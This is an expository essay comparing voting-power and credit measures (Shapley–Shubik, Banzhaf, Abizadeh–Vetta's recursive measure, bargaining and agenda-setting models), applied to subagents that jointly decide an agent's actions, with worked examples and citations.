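*Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) keeps efficiency, weakens transfer and adds an assumption called self-duality. Every voting rule has a dual, in which a coalition wins if it can block the action under the original rule. In the example, A can block alone, and so can B and C together. Self-duality requires each member to have the same score under a rule and its dual. The Shapley–Shubik index satisfies this requirement because a subagent that completes a winning coalition in one order completes a blocking coalition in the reverse order.

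Given self-duality, efficiency, symmetry and the null player condition, Abe proves that transfer only has to hold among rules without a veto player. A has a veto in the example, so this limited axiom doesn't apply directly. It does apply to the dual, because nobody belongs to every blocking coalition. A blocking coalition must contain A or B, and also A or C. Under either requirement alone, A scores 1/2. If meeting either one were enough, any of the three could block alone, and A would score 1/3. By transfer, A's score in the dual is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and by self-duality A has the same score in the original rule.

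Without self-duality, a measure could give A, B and C 1/3 each under this rule, agree with the Shapley–Shubik index everywhere else, and still satisfy Abe's other conditions. It is less clear that a measure should be self-dual. A measure that treats starting and blocking an action alike can't distinguish a subagent that can veto an action from one that can trigger it, while Coleman's two powers can. I'd want to know which power a subagent had over a dangerous action.

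### Credit where contributions overlap

The best case for Shapley credit comes from situations where leave-one-out effects add up to an absurd total. *Shapley values* gives the invention of calculus as an example. Without Newton, Leibniz would still have invented calculus, and vice versa, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero and neither gets any credit. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit.

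The essay also gives an example of the opposite problem. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project that needs $2,000 and produces 15 units of benefit, or separately fund two projects that produce 10 units each. In the joint project each has a leave-one-out effect of 15, because it fails if either withdraws. A donor who wants to maximise this effect will choose the joint project, although the separate ones produce 20 units in total. The Shapley value gives each donor 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so a donor who maximises it will choose the better option.

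Without coordination, people who each maximise their Shapley value per dollar can fail to maximise the total, contrary to the essay's claim. Suppose the joint project were worth 30 units and Bob had already committed his money elsewhere. Alice would gain nothing by half-funding it, so she would stay with her separate project, and the pair would produce 20 units instead of the 30 they could have had.

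The A, B, C rule also appears in the essay, where an organisation has several equally good applicants for a job. With two applicants, the organisation gets 2/3 of the credit and each applicant 1/6. With three, it gets 3/4 and each applicant 1/12. Each applicant's leave-one-out effect is zero, but the Shapley value gives each some credit, which shrinks as the number of substitutes grows.

Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Potential, Value, and Consistency*, prove that the Shapley values for v are always the leave-one-out effects on another function, P. This is the only function that is 0 for the empty coalition and whose leave-one-out effects add up to v for every coalition. In the yes/no example, P is 0 for each single subagent. For {A, B}, removing either member leaves 0, so each effect equals P. The two effects must add up to 1, so P is 1/2. P is also 1/2 for {A, C}, and it is 0 for {B, C}. For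 all three subagents, removing A leaves 0 and removing B or C leaves 1/2, so the effects add up to 1 only if P is 2/3. A's Shapley value is therefore 2/3 - 0 = 2/3, and B's and C's are each 2/3 - 1/2 = 1/6.

### Credit doesn't predict the effect of a change

But P is a construction, and the effect of altering a subagent is a change in v. Newton gets half the credit for calculus, although removing him would not reduce v at all. Alice gets 7.5 units for the joint project, and removing her would reduce v by 15. A share of credit can be higher or lower than the effect of a change, and we can't tell which from the share alone.

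Three equal subagents that all vote yes each get 1/3 of the credit, whether the rule needs three yes votes, two or one. If one of them switches to no, the agent stops under the three-vote rule but carries on under the other two. So you can't predict from the credits alone what switching even one vote would do.

Adding up credits doesn't predict the effect of removing a group either. When A, B and C all say yes, B and C hold 1/3 of the credit between them, but removing both stops the agent from acting at all, rather than making it a third less likely to act. To predict the effect of removing them, we need the value of the coalition that remains, v({A}) = 0, which the Shapley value averages together with the values of the other coalitions.

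## Why do the Banzhaf and Shapley measures disagree?

The Banzhaf and Shapley measures can rank the parts of a system differently for the same game. Suppose a system has four components, a, b, c and d, and v is its score on a task when only the components in a given coalition are working. The system scores 3 with a alone, with a and b, or with a and d. It scores 0 with b, c or d alone, or with b and d. It scores 5 with every other non-empty coalition.

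| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 25/12 | 7/12 | 7/4 | 7/12 |
| Banzhaf measure | 19/8 | 7/8 | 21/8 | 7/8 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Component a has the highest Shapley value, but c has the highest Banzhaf measure. The leave-one-out effects don't distinguish a from c. They are all zero, because any three components score 5, just as all four do.

Both measures average the same marginal contributions, so the disagreement must come from the weights.

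| Size of coalition joined | Number of coalitions | a's total contribution | c's total contribution | Shapley weight of each | Banzhaf weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 3 | 11 | 12 | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

Over the eight coalitions, c contributes 21 points and a contributes 19, so c is ahead if every coalition counts equally. But on its own, a contributes 3 points and c contributes none. The Shapley value gives each size of coalition a quarter of the weight, because in a random order of joining, a component is equally likely to come first, second, third or last. The empty coalition has a quarter to itself, while the three one-member coalitions share a quarter, as do the three two-member coalitions. Each point a earns alone therefore counts three times as much as a point earned by joining a coalition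 of one or two members, which is enough to put a ahead.

The two sets of weights differ more as the number of components grows. With ten components, the Shapley value gives a tenth of the weight to what a component does on its own, while the Banzhaf measure gives it 1/512. Almost half of the Banzhaf weight goes to coalitions of four or five of the other nine components, so a Banzhaf score mostly reflects what a component does when about half of the others are working.

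### Why the rankings agree in weighted votes

Under both measures, the gap between the scores of two members i and j is a weighted sum of differences, with positive weights. Each coalition that contains neither member contributes one difference, which is its value with i added minus its value with j added. In the four-component game, adding a gives 3 more than adding c when nothing else is working. When only b is working, adding c gives 5 and adding a gives 3, so c is ahead by 2, and the same is true when only d is working. When b and d are both working, adding a or c gives the same value. Changing the weights can reverse the order of a and c only because some of the differences favour a and others favour c.

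This can't happen in a weighted vote. If a member with more votes replaces a member with fewer in a winning coalition, the coalition still wins, so none of the differences favours the smaller member. Tomiyama proved in 1987 that the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices rank the members of every weighted majority game in the same order, as Freixas (2010) recounts in *On Ordinal Equivalence of the Shapley and Banzhaf Values for Cooperative Games*.

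Diffo Lambo and Moulen (2002), in *Ordinal equivalence of power notions in voting games*, showed that both rankings follow from who can replace whom exactly when the voting rule is "swap robust". This means that if two winning coalitions exchange one member each, at least one of them still wins. Weighted voting is swap robust because an exchange leaves the two coalitions' combined votes unchanged, so they can't both fall below the threshold. A rule that needs either A and B or C and D is not swap robust. If {A, B} and {C, D} exchange B and C, they become {A, C} and {B, D}, and both lose.

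*On the ordinal equivalence of the Johnston, Banzhaf and Shapley power indices* (Freixas, Marciniak and Pons, 2012) extended the agreement to a wider class of rules that includes most real examples of yes/no voting systems. For graded games, Freixas identified classes in which the two values give the same ranking, but the four-component game shows that they don't always do so. Even when the rankings agree, the measures can differ on the amount of influence. In the party example, A has three times B's influence by the Banzhaf measure and four times by the Shapley–Shubik index.

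### What each measure assumes about the other votes

Straffin (1977), in *Homogeneity, independence, and power indices*, explained the difference in terms of how people vote. Suppose A, B and C each say yes with probability p, and the agent acts if A and at least one of B and C say yes. A is pivotal unless B and C both say no, so it is pivotal with probability 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p². B is pivotal when A says yes and C says no, which has probability p(1 − p), and C is pivotal with the same probability.

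If the members vote independently and p is 1/2, these formulas give 3/4 for A and 1/4 each for B and C. These are the Banzhaf scores. Now suppose that p is unknown but the same for everybody, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Some proposals are popular with all the subagents, and others are unpopular with all of them. To get the overall chance of being pivotal, we average over p:

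A: ∫₀¹ (2p − p²) dp = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3

B: ∫₀¹ (p − p²) dp = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6

These are the Shapley–Shubik scores. The match holds for every game because a shared tendency of this kind makes every number of yes votes, from none to all, equally likely, and averaging over orders of joining gives the same weights. When members instead vote by independent coin flips, close to half of them tend to vote yes.

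By the same method, if each of the other components is working with probability p, a's average contribution minus c's is (1 − p)(3 − 7p). So a contributes more when p is below 3/7, and c contributes more when p is above it. The Banzhaf measure uses p = 1/2, so it ranks c slightly higher. The Shapley value averages over all values of p and ranks a higher, because a's lead reaches 3 points at low values of p, while c's lead never exceeds 4/7 of a point. Someone who knows how often the other components are working could use that value of p instead of either measure.

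Straffin's account also explains why the Shapley–Shubik index is the same under unanimity and majority rule. When seven voters flip coins, each is pivotal far more often under majority rule than under unanimity. If they instead share an unknown probability of voting yes, unanimous support becomes much more common and close votes become rarer. Each voter's chance of being pivotal is then exactly 1/7 under both rules. The index could therefore be a good measure of influence in a group that tends to agree, although it looks wrong for independent voters.

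### Do real votes look like coin flips?

Election results can be used to test whether people vote independently. If every voter flipped a coin, random differences would average out more in large states, so percentage margins would be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, compared this prediction with state results in US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000 by fitting a curve in which the margin is proportional to a power of the number of voters. Coin flips imply an exponent of −0.5, and an exponent of 0 would mean that a state's size makes no difference to the margin. The best fit was −0.16. Elections to US state legislatures and Congress, and national elections in Europe, also gave exponents closer to 0 than to −0.5.

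The likely reason is that voters change their minds together, for example after a recession or a scandal. In 2000, California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont. If it had behaved like 38 independent Vermonts, its vote share would have been about a sixth as variable as Vermont's, but large states are about as hard to forecast as small ones. Gelman and his colleagues removed the shared swings from the presidential data by shifting each year's results so that the national vote was tied, and by reassigning congressional districts to states at random. The exponent became −0.494, almost exactly the value expected if voters flipped coins.

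The chance of casting a decisive vote is therefore roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of voters, rather than 1/√n. This undermines Penrose's rule that a country with four times as many people should get a delegate with twice the power. Gelman and colleagues conclude that giving delegates votes in proportion to population is basically fair.

Subagents that read the same input probably have correlated verdicts too, and the correlation matters more when there are many subagents. Suppose they decide by majority, and their shared probability of voting yes varies between inputs around a mean of 1/2, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. Among 101 subagents, each one's chance of being pivotal falls from about 8% under coin flips to just under 6%. Among 10,001, it falls from about 0.8% to 0.08%. So in a large system, the Banzhaf measure could overstate a subagent's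 influence by a factor of ten even if each pair of subagents is only slightly correlated.

If we can observe the subagents' verdicts on many inputs, we can record how often each combination of votes occurs and weight the pivotal positions by those frequencies, instead of assuming coin flips or a uniform shared tendency. *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2021) treats the Banzhaf measure as a special case of this approach where all combinations are equally likely. The result would apply only to inputs like the ones we recorded.

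Correlation also makes it risky to infer influence from how often the agent acts after a subagent says yes. *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gelman, 2003) defines a voter's power as the probability that a motion passes given the voter's yes, minus the probability given the voter's no. When votes are independent, this equals the chance of being pivotal. But suppose we add a fourth subagent, D, to the party example, and its vote doesn't count. If all four have the same unknown tendency to say yes, the agent acts 60% of the time when D says yes and only 23% of the time when D says no. D appears to have a large effect, but its vote is only evidence of how A, B and C voted.

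### Influence over an outcome or a share of a prize

According to *In Memoriam*, Fara and Miller's obituary of Felsenthal, he and Machover concluded in 1995 that the Shapley–Shubik index was the only reasonable one because it satisfied several appealing postulates that the Banzhaf index failed. Three years later, they and William Zwicker found another plausible postulate that the Banzhaf index satisfied and the Shapley–Shubik index failed. This conflict led them to distinguish I-power, a voter's influence over the outcome, from P-power, a voter's expected share of a prize.

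*Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2000) assumes that, for I-power, each voter judges a proposal on its merits and the result affects everybody, however they voted. Nobody has to bargain, so the votes can be secret. For P-power, only the winners receive the prize. The voters bargain over it and make binding agreements, so they need to know who voted for what. If three subagents decide whether a person goes to a party, their influence is a matter of I-power, but it becomes a matter of P-power if the winning subagents get to divide the person's free evening among their favourite activities.

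They assign the Banzhaf measure to I-power because it is the probability of deciding the outcome when nothing is known about the voters. They assign the Shapley–Shubik index to P-power because it comes from a theory about dividing payoffs and the voters' values always add up to a fixed total. The argument for assigning the Shapley–Shubik index to P-power is weaker. They don't think the random order of joining is a realistic model of bargaining, and they note that Shapley and Shubik themselves called it "just a convenient conceptual device". Machover says that nobody has a convincing bargaining model for simple games with more than two players. The index therefore has to rely on Shapley's axioms, which he considers a rather vulnerable justification.

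*Standard Voting Power Indices Work* offers some experimental support for using the indices in bargaining. Participants controlled blocks of votes and traded support in online chat rooms. Two standard indices reflected the blocks' power, but the blocks' shares of the votes did not. The result applies to people who trade votes, so it doesn't support the coin-flip model of elections.

Straffin's model is a problem for any strict rule that each index measures a different kind of power. It gives the Shapley–Shubik index as a probability of being pivotal, without payoffs or bargaining, and it applies to secret votes. Machover accepts that the index then measures I-power, but says it is no longer an a priori measure, which would assume nothing about the voters, because voters in the model are "clones" that vote in a highly correlated way. But coin flips are also an assumption about how people vote.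 If we know that several subagents read the same input, a shared tendency is probably a better starting point than independence.

Felsenthal and Machover also defend a priori measures against the complaint that such measures ignore voters' preferences. They argue that it is worth knowing how a decision rule distributes power, even if this doesn't predict particular votes. That is a good defence for someone designing a rule, but it doesn't help someone who wants to predict what an existing agent will do.

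### One axiom apart

The formal difference between the two indices is small. *Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices revisited* (Laruelle and Valenciano, 2001) replaces most of the usual axioms with conditions stated directly in terms of power. Only one axiom in this system separates the two indices, for rules under which two coalitions without a common member can't both win.

To see what kind of condition separates the two measures, suppose A and C no longer form a winning coalition without B, so the agent acts only if A and B both say yes.

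| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Banzhaf measure | −1/4 | +1/4 | −1/4 |
| Change in Shapley–Shubik index | −1/6 | +1/3 | −1/6 |

Under the Banzhaf measure, each member gains or loses one pivotal position, so every score changes by the same amount. Under the Shapley–Shubik index, the total gain equals the total loss, so B gains twice as much as A and C each lose. The same pattern appears whenever we remove a winning coalition that contains no smaller winning coalition, provided some members are outside it. Equal changes make sense if we are counting opportunities to decide. If the members are dividing a prize, it makes sense for gains and losses to balance, since whatever some members lose, others must gain.

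So you can't use the axiom to choose between the measures unless you have already decided what to measure. Abizadeh and Vetta argue more broadly that nobody has found a set of independently justified axioms that singles out one measure. They prefer to start with a concept of power and then check whether a measure of it behaves sensibly.

### Testing the measures with paradoxes

A sensible requirement is that no subagent should gain power by giving votes away or lose it by receiving them. Suppose five subagents have 5, 3, 1, 1 and 1 votes, and the agent needs 8 to act. The largest subagent has 9 of the 19 pivotal positions, so its Banzhaf index is 47%. If it gives one vote to the second-largest, both have 4 votes and a veto, and the other three no longer matter. The donor's Banzhaf index rises to 50%, which violates the requirement, but its Banzhaf measure falls from 9/16 to 1/2 and its Shapley–Shubik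 index falls from 0.55 to 0.5. Donating a vote never lowers the recipient's marginal contributions or raises the donor's, so any fixed weighted average of these contributions meets the requirement.

A similar requirement applies to blocs, groups of members that permanently merge into a single voter. A bloc can do anything its strongest member could do, so it shouldn't have less power than that member had. The Banzhaf index violates this requirement too. Suppose seven subagents have 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 votes, and the agent needs 11 to act. If the largest subagent absorbs one with a single vote, its Banzhaf index falls from 47.8% to 47.2%, while its Banzhaf measure rises from 33/64 to 17/32. The Banzhaf measure and the Shapley–Shubik index both satisfy the requirement in general.

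The choice between the Banzhaf index and the Banzhaf measure has led to disagreement in debates about the European Union. Garrett and Tsebelis asked why four Mediterranean governments would vote as a bloc if doing so lowered their combined Banzhaf index from about 0.32 to 0.247. Felsenthal and Machover replied that the bloc's Banzhaf measure would be 0.355, higher than its members' total of 0.325 when they vote separately. They also warned against reading too much into that total, because the members' chances of being pivotal overlap.

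The Shapley–Shubik index fails a different test, the bicameral postulate, which requires that the relative power of two members stay the same if their decision also needs approval from a separate chamber. The simplest such chamber has one member with a veto. If we add a subagent, D, who must also approve before the agent can act, the Banzhaf measures of A, B and C all fall by half, so A's is still three times B's. But A's Shapley–Shubik index rises from four times B's to five times.

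Felsenthal and Machover took this as a reason to reject the Shapley–Shubik index as a measure of a priori influence. But the result makes sense under Straffin's model. If D says yes, the shared tendency to say yes is probably high, so C has probably said yes too. The agent is then less likely to need B's yes, but it always needs A's. The postulate is reasonable when D's vote gives no information about the other votes, but subagents that read the same input don't meet that condition.

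*The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2022) proposes further tests of how a measure treats members with a veto, called blockers. In one test, a bloc that contains a blocker shouldn't have more power than its members had in total before they formed it. Both measures fail this test. Three subagents that must all agree have a Banzhaf measure of 1/4 each, or 3/4 in total, but a bloc of all three decides everything and scores 1. In the party example, a bloc of A and B also scores 1 because it decides everything, but their separate Shapley–Shubik indices add up to only 5/6. The Shapley–Shubik index passes a weaker version of the test that applies only when all the bloc's members are blockers.

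Another test is whether a blocker gets at least 1/k of a dictator's power when it belongs to a group of k subagents that can together make the agent act. The Shapley–Shubik index always meets this minimum, but the Banzhaf measure can fall far below it. When ten subagents must all agree, each is a blocker and should get at least 1/10, but each has a Banzhaf measure of 1/512.

These failures don't seem to be strong evidence against the Banzhaf measure. When three subagents must all agree, any one of them is usually powerless because at least one of the others says no. Merging subagents into a bloc removes the disagreement between them, so the bloc's extra influence is real. Felsenthal and Machover's warning about adding overlapping probabilities applies here again. There is also no reason why a member of a ten-person body that must be unanimous should decide the outcome a tenth of the time.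 The minimum is more convincing for shares of credit than for chances of changing the outcome.

### Credit for an outcome that was already assured

Abizadeh and Vetta propose a recursive measure to address a weakness shared by the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik measures. Suppose three subagents decide by majority and all say yes. None of them is pivotal, because the other two votes would have been enough. Abizadeh and Vetta think the subagents still helped to cause the result, and their measure gives partial credit in such cases.

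The calculation changes votes on the winning side one at a time, without changing the outcome. In the unanimous majority vote, switching any one of the three votes to no still leaves a 2–1 majority for yes. Each subagent is pivotal in two of the three resulting situations, so it scores 2/3 for the original vote. In general, a pivotal member scores 1 and a member on the losing side scores 0. Any other member gets the average of its scores in all the situations we can reach by switching one winning-side vote without changing the outcome, and we calculate those scores by the same rules.

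We can also think of this as a random walk that starts from the actual votes. We keep switching randomly chosen votes on the winning side, but never one that would change the outcome. A member's score is the chance that it becomes pivotal at some point.

In the party example, when everybody says yes, A is pivotal and scores 1. If we switch either B or C to no, the other becomes pivotal, so B and C score 1/2 each, although their leave-one-out effects are both 0. When everybody says no, we consider switches to yes that leave the outcome at no. If A switches first, B and C both become pivotal. If B or C switches first, A becomes pivotal. A therefore scores 2/3, and B and C score 1/3 each.

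Abizadeh and Vetta calculate a member's overall score by averaging over all combinations of votes, with equal weights if nothing is known about the voters. A scores 5/6, and B and C each score 17/48, or about 0.35. The Banzhaf measure is 3/4 for A and 1/4 each for B and C. The recursive measure passes all of Abizadeh and Vetta's tests.

| Requirement | Banzhaf measure | Shapley–Shubik index | Recursive measure |
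|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving votes or forming a bloc doesn't reduce power | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bloc with one blocker doesn't exceed its members' total | No | No | Yes |
| Bloc made up of blockers doesn't exceed its members' total | No | Yes | Yes |
| Blocker has at least 1/k of a dictator's power | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adding a blocker preserves relative power | Yes | No | Yes |

The last row uses Abizadeh and Vetta's revision of the requirement. They treat power to help produce a yes separately from power to help produce a no, because partial credit can make the two unequal. In their version, adding a member that can block a yes need only preserve the other members' relative power over yes outcomes. They argue that Felsenthal and Machover's original version is unreasonable for measures that give partial credit. They may be right, but the recursive measure then passes a test that the measure's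 own inventors revised with such measures in mind.

A more serious limitation is that the random-walk measure stays close to 1/2 in large groups, however many subagents there are. Suppose 101 subagents decide by majority and all say yes. The random walk stops when 51 yes votes remain, so each subagent has a 51/101 chance of becoming pivotal, or about 50%. The average chance over all combinations of votes is also exactly 51/101. This average is 2/3 with three subagents and still just over 1/2 with a million and one. The Banzhaf measure is 8% for 101 subagents and less than 0.1% for a million and one.

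The recursive measure may still be useful for assigning credit after a decision, and some causal theories of responsibility also give partial credit for outcomes that no one person could have prevented. But a subagent can have a recursive score of one half even if its vote almost never changes what the agent does.

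## What if subagents bargain, trade or persuade rather than vote?

Instead of counting votes, an agent can choose between two options by multiplying each subagent's strength of preference by a weight and taking the option with the higher total. Suppose the first subagent has weight 0.6 and a preference of strength 1, whichever option it prefers, and the second has weight 0.4 and a preference of strength 2. The first always adds 0.6 to its preferred option and the second always adds 0.8. The second therefore decides every choice, so its Banzhaf measure is 1 and the first's is 0, although the first has the larger weight.

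If the second subagent's preference has strength 2 half the time and strength 1 the other half, the first subagent decides whenever the strength is 1, because 0.6 is more than 0.4. Each subagent then decides half the choices. The weights are the same in both cases, so we can't determine who has influence from them unless we also know how strong the preferences tend to be.

Utilities have no natural unit, which makes this worse. Multiplying all of a subagent's utilities by ten doesn't change which options or gambles it prefers, but in a sum it has the same effect as multiplying the subagent's weight by ten. A common remedy is to rescale each subagent's utilities so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1. With two options, both subagents then have preferences of strength 1, and the first decides every time.

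But rescaling makes the result depend on which options are on the list. Suppose the first subagent rates a party 1 and the cinema 0, while the second rates the party 0 and the cinema 1. The party wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Now add a run in the rain, which the first subagent rates −1 and the second rates 0. After rescaling, the first subagent's ratings are 1 for the party, 1/2 for the cinema and 0 for the run, which halves the gap between the party and the cinema. The party still totals 0.6, but the cinema totals 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, so the agent goes to the cinema.

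### When the outcome is a number

A subagent's weight can equal its influence when the agent chooses from a continuous range. Suppose the first subagent wants to stay at the party for one hour and the second for four. If each subagent's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal, the weighted sum of losses is lowest at the weighted average, 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 hours. Raising the second subagent's ideal by an hour adds 0.4 hours to the stay, which matches its weight of 0.4.

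If the loss is instead proportional to the distance, the agent leaves after one hour, because each further hour would increase the first subagent's loss by 0.6 and reduce the second's by only 0.4. The agent would still leave after one hour if the second subagent wanted to stay for ten.

With more subagents, proportional losses lead to the weighted median, the point where the weights, added up from the lowest ideal, pass half the total. Kurz's *Influence in Systems with Convex Decisions* gives an example with weights of 5, 4, 3 and 1. As with Nassau County's votes, any two of the three largest weights add up to more than half the total, so those three subagents have equal influence and the fourth has none.

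Kurz also extends both voting indices to outcomes on a scale. The Banzhaf version measures how far a subagent can still move the outcome after all the others have announced their positions. In the Shapley–Shubik version, the subagents announce their positions in a random order, and each gets credit for how much its announcement narrows the range of possible outcomes.

Suppose the outcome is the median of three positions, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The first announcement leaves the full range possible, because the other two subagents could still bring the median to 0 or to 1. The second removes 2/3 of the range on average, because the median must then lie between the two announced positions, which are 1/3 apart on average. The third removes the remaining 1/3. Each subagent's average over all orders is therefore 1/3. The Banzhaf version also gives 1/3, since that is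 how far the last subagent can move the median on average, but in a yes/no majority vote among three, the Banzhaf measure is 1/2.

### Power as sensitivity

Napel and Widgrén (2002), in *Strategic Power Revisited*, propose a measure that also covers procedures in which members anticipate each other's behaviour. First find the equilibrium outcome, which results when no member could do better by changing its own behaviour alone. Then shift one member's preferences slightly and see how far the equilibrium outcome moves. If λ(i) is member i's ideal point and x* is the equilibrium outcome, the member's power in that situation is

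D(i) = ∂x*/∂λ(i)

Averaging D(i) over the preferences that might occur measures power before anybody's preferences are known. For yes/no votes, one can replace the derivative with the difference that changing a vote makes. Suitable assumptions about how members vote then give the Banzhaf measure or the Shapley–Shubik index.

Suppose three subagents with ideal points of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 decide by majority, and any of them may make proposals. The outcome is the median, 0.5. The middle subagent has power 1, because any small change in its ideal point moves the outcome by the same amount, and the other two have power 0. If the ideal points are random and independent, each subagent is in the middle a third of the time, so its average power is 1/3.

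When subagents have different numbers of votes and every ordering of their ideal points is equally likely, a subagent's chance of being the weighted median is its Shapley–Shubik index. The survey *Voting power* therefore recommends this index as a first approximation when proposals respond to members' preferences along a spectrum. It recommends the Banzhaf measure when proposals come from outside and don't respond to those preferences.

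A derivative describes only small changes. The subagent at 0.9 has no power by this measure, but if its ideal fell to 0.3, the outcome would fall from 0.5 to 0.3. Napel and Widgrén therefore also suggest a version that measures the largest effect any change in a member's preferences could have.

### Bargaining and the fallback

In Nash bargaining, the subagents choose the option that maximises the product of their gains over a fallback, which is what each gets if they fail to agree. Suppose two subagents divide a free evening of four hours. Each values all its hours equally, and neither gets anything without an agreement. If the first gets h hours, the product is h(4 − h), which is highest when each gets two hours.

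Suppose the first subagent would get one hour even without an agreement. The product becomes (h − 1)(4 − h), which is highest at 2.5 hours, so the first subagent gains half an hour although neither subagent's preferences have changed. It gains the same half hour if a breakdown would instead cost the second subagent an hour, because the product is then h(5 − h). This shows how a human-aligned subagent could gain influence from a warning it never gives, as Ngo suggests. If the others believe it would warn people after a breakdown, their fallback is worse.

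Nash bargaining avoids the scaling problem of a weighted sum. If a subagent feels more strongly about everything, so that all its utilities are ten times as large, the product is also ten times as large for every option, and the same option wins.

Other changes in preferences do affect how the hours are split. If the first subagent comes to value each extra hour less than the one before, with a utility equal to the square root of its hours, it gets 1⅓ hours instead of two. If it comes to enjoy whatever happens when talks fail, its fallback improves and it gets more hours.

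### An internal market

In an internal market, subagents pay for influence. Suppose two subagents bid tokens each evening for the right to choose the activity. The higher bidder chooses and pays the lower bid, and neither subagent plans ahead. The first subagent has 10 tokens and values the choice at 3, so it bids 3. The second values the choice at 6 but has only 4 tokens, so it bids 4. On the first evening, the second subagent wins, pays 3 and has 1 token left. It can bid only 1 on the second evening, so the first subagent wins.

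Raising the second subagent's valuation from 6 to 60 would change nothing, because it can't bid more than it owns, but raising the first subagent's valuation from 3 to 5 would let it win the first evening. A small change in preferences matters only if the subagent can afford a higher bid and the bids are close.

Even the first subagent's losing bid affects who wins the second evening. If the first subagent hadn't cared about the first evening, the second subagent would have paid nothing, kept its 4 tokens and won the second evening too. A measure that covered only the first evening would miss this, so anyone measuring influence in a market has to decide how many later choices to include. The same problem arises in Wentworth's financial market, where past trades determine each trader's wealth.

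### Choosing the options

A subagent that chooses the options can move the decision toward what it wants without having the most votes. Suppose B proposes how long to stay at the party, and A can only accept the proposal or keep the agent at home. A's ideal is one hour and B's is four. A prefers whichever option is closer to its ideal. Staying at home is one hour away from that ideal, so A accepts any stay of up to two hours, and B proposes two.

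If A's ideal rises by half an hour, B can propose three hours, which lengthens the stay by an hour, twice the change in A's ideal. A small change in B's ideal doesn't change the outcome, because A's veto limits what B can propose. By Napel and Widgrén's measure, A has a power of 2 and B has none. Yet A is no better off than at home, while B has moved the outcome as close to its own ideal as A allows. The measure shows how much the outcome responds to each subagent's preferences, which is different from how much each benefits.

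The powers reverse if A's ideal is three hours. A would then accept anything up to six hours, so B gets the four it wants. The length of the stay now changes with small changes in B's ideal but not in A's.

In Napel and Widgrén's example, an agenda setter makes a single offer to five voters and needs four of them to accept. All ideal points are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the outcome stays at 0 if the offer is rejected. The setter has to satisfy the voter with the second-lowest ideal point. That voter limits the offer 37.5% of the time, and the outcome then moves by twice any change in the voter's ideal point. Each of the five has a 7.5% chance of being the voter who limits the offer, and therefore an average power of 0.15. The setter gets its ideal point the other 62.5% of the time, so its average power is 0.625. The five voters' average powers add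 up to 0.75, which is more than the setter's.

Control over the order of votes can matter as much as control over proposals. Suppose three subagents rank three options, from best to worst, as x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. A majority prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. A chair with no vote puts two options to a majority vote, then puts the winner against the third. If all the subagents vote for the option they prefer in each round, the third option always wins, so the chair can get any outcome. If they look ahead, each order produces a different winner, but every option still wins under some order, so the chair can still get any outcome as long as it knows how they will vote.

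### Do preferences belong in a measure of power?

Steunenberg, Schmidtchen and Koboldt proposed an index in 1999 that scores members by how close the outcome comes, on average, to what they want. Napel and Widgrén object that this measures success rather than power. In their example, the options are −1, 0 and 1, and the status quo is 0. One member always wants 0, and the other two independently want each option a third of the time. A majority leaves the status quo only when the other two both want −1 or both want 1, which happens in two of nine cases. On average, the outcome is 2/9 away from what the first member wants and 4/9 away from what each of the others wants. If ties preserve the status quo, taking away the first member's vote changes no outcome, so the index still ranks that member as the most powerful.

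Felsenthal and Machover are more favourable to this index, and prove that it equals a constant multiple of the Banzhaf measure when the options are arranged symmetrically and all preferences and proposals are independent and uniformly random. Napel and Widgrén don't find this surprising, because under independent coin flips a member's chance of getting its way is also a rescaled Banzhaf measure. This result doesn't help when preferences are correlated, because a powerless subagent that usually agrees with a powerful one will then score well.

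Braham and Holler (2005), in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, make a broader objection, also directed at Napel and Widgrén, that a member's own preferences have no place in a measure of its power. They argue that power is an ability, and that being unwilling to do something is different from being unable to do it. Braham (2004), in *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*, illustrates a version of the argument with Robinson Crusoe, who has an e-book of *Treasure Island* and a DVD of a Wagner opera. He would never choose the opera, but he is still able to watch it.

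The dispute also covers the rule under which A needs the support of B or C. Suppose the winners share a prize and A offers B almost nothing, threatening to turn to C if B refuses. A rational B accepts, since a little is better than nothing, and so would C. Napel and Widgrén concluded that B and C are more or less powerless, although each has a Banzhaf measure of 1/4. Braham replies that either could still refuse, and that if B doesn't know whether C has already refused, B may be able to hold out for more.

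B's preference for a small share over nothing is only part of the explanation. As long as C accepts a tiny share, A loses nothing if B refuses. B's vote is pivotal only when C refuses, and A's offer makes that unlikely. C's preferences therefore matter too, and Braham and Holler's argument doesn't exclude them.

Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, reply that a member's preferences affect what others do, and so affect which outcomes the member can bring about. If A knows that B dislikes parties, A may never invite B to vote on one. They also question the line between inability and unwillingness. Braham would remove an option from the list if a phobia made someone unable to choose it, but would keep it if the person only had a strong aversion to it. Since there is no sharp boundary between aversions and phobias, a small difference in feeling could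 abruptly change measured power.

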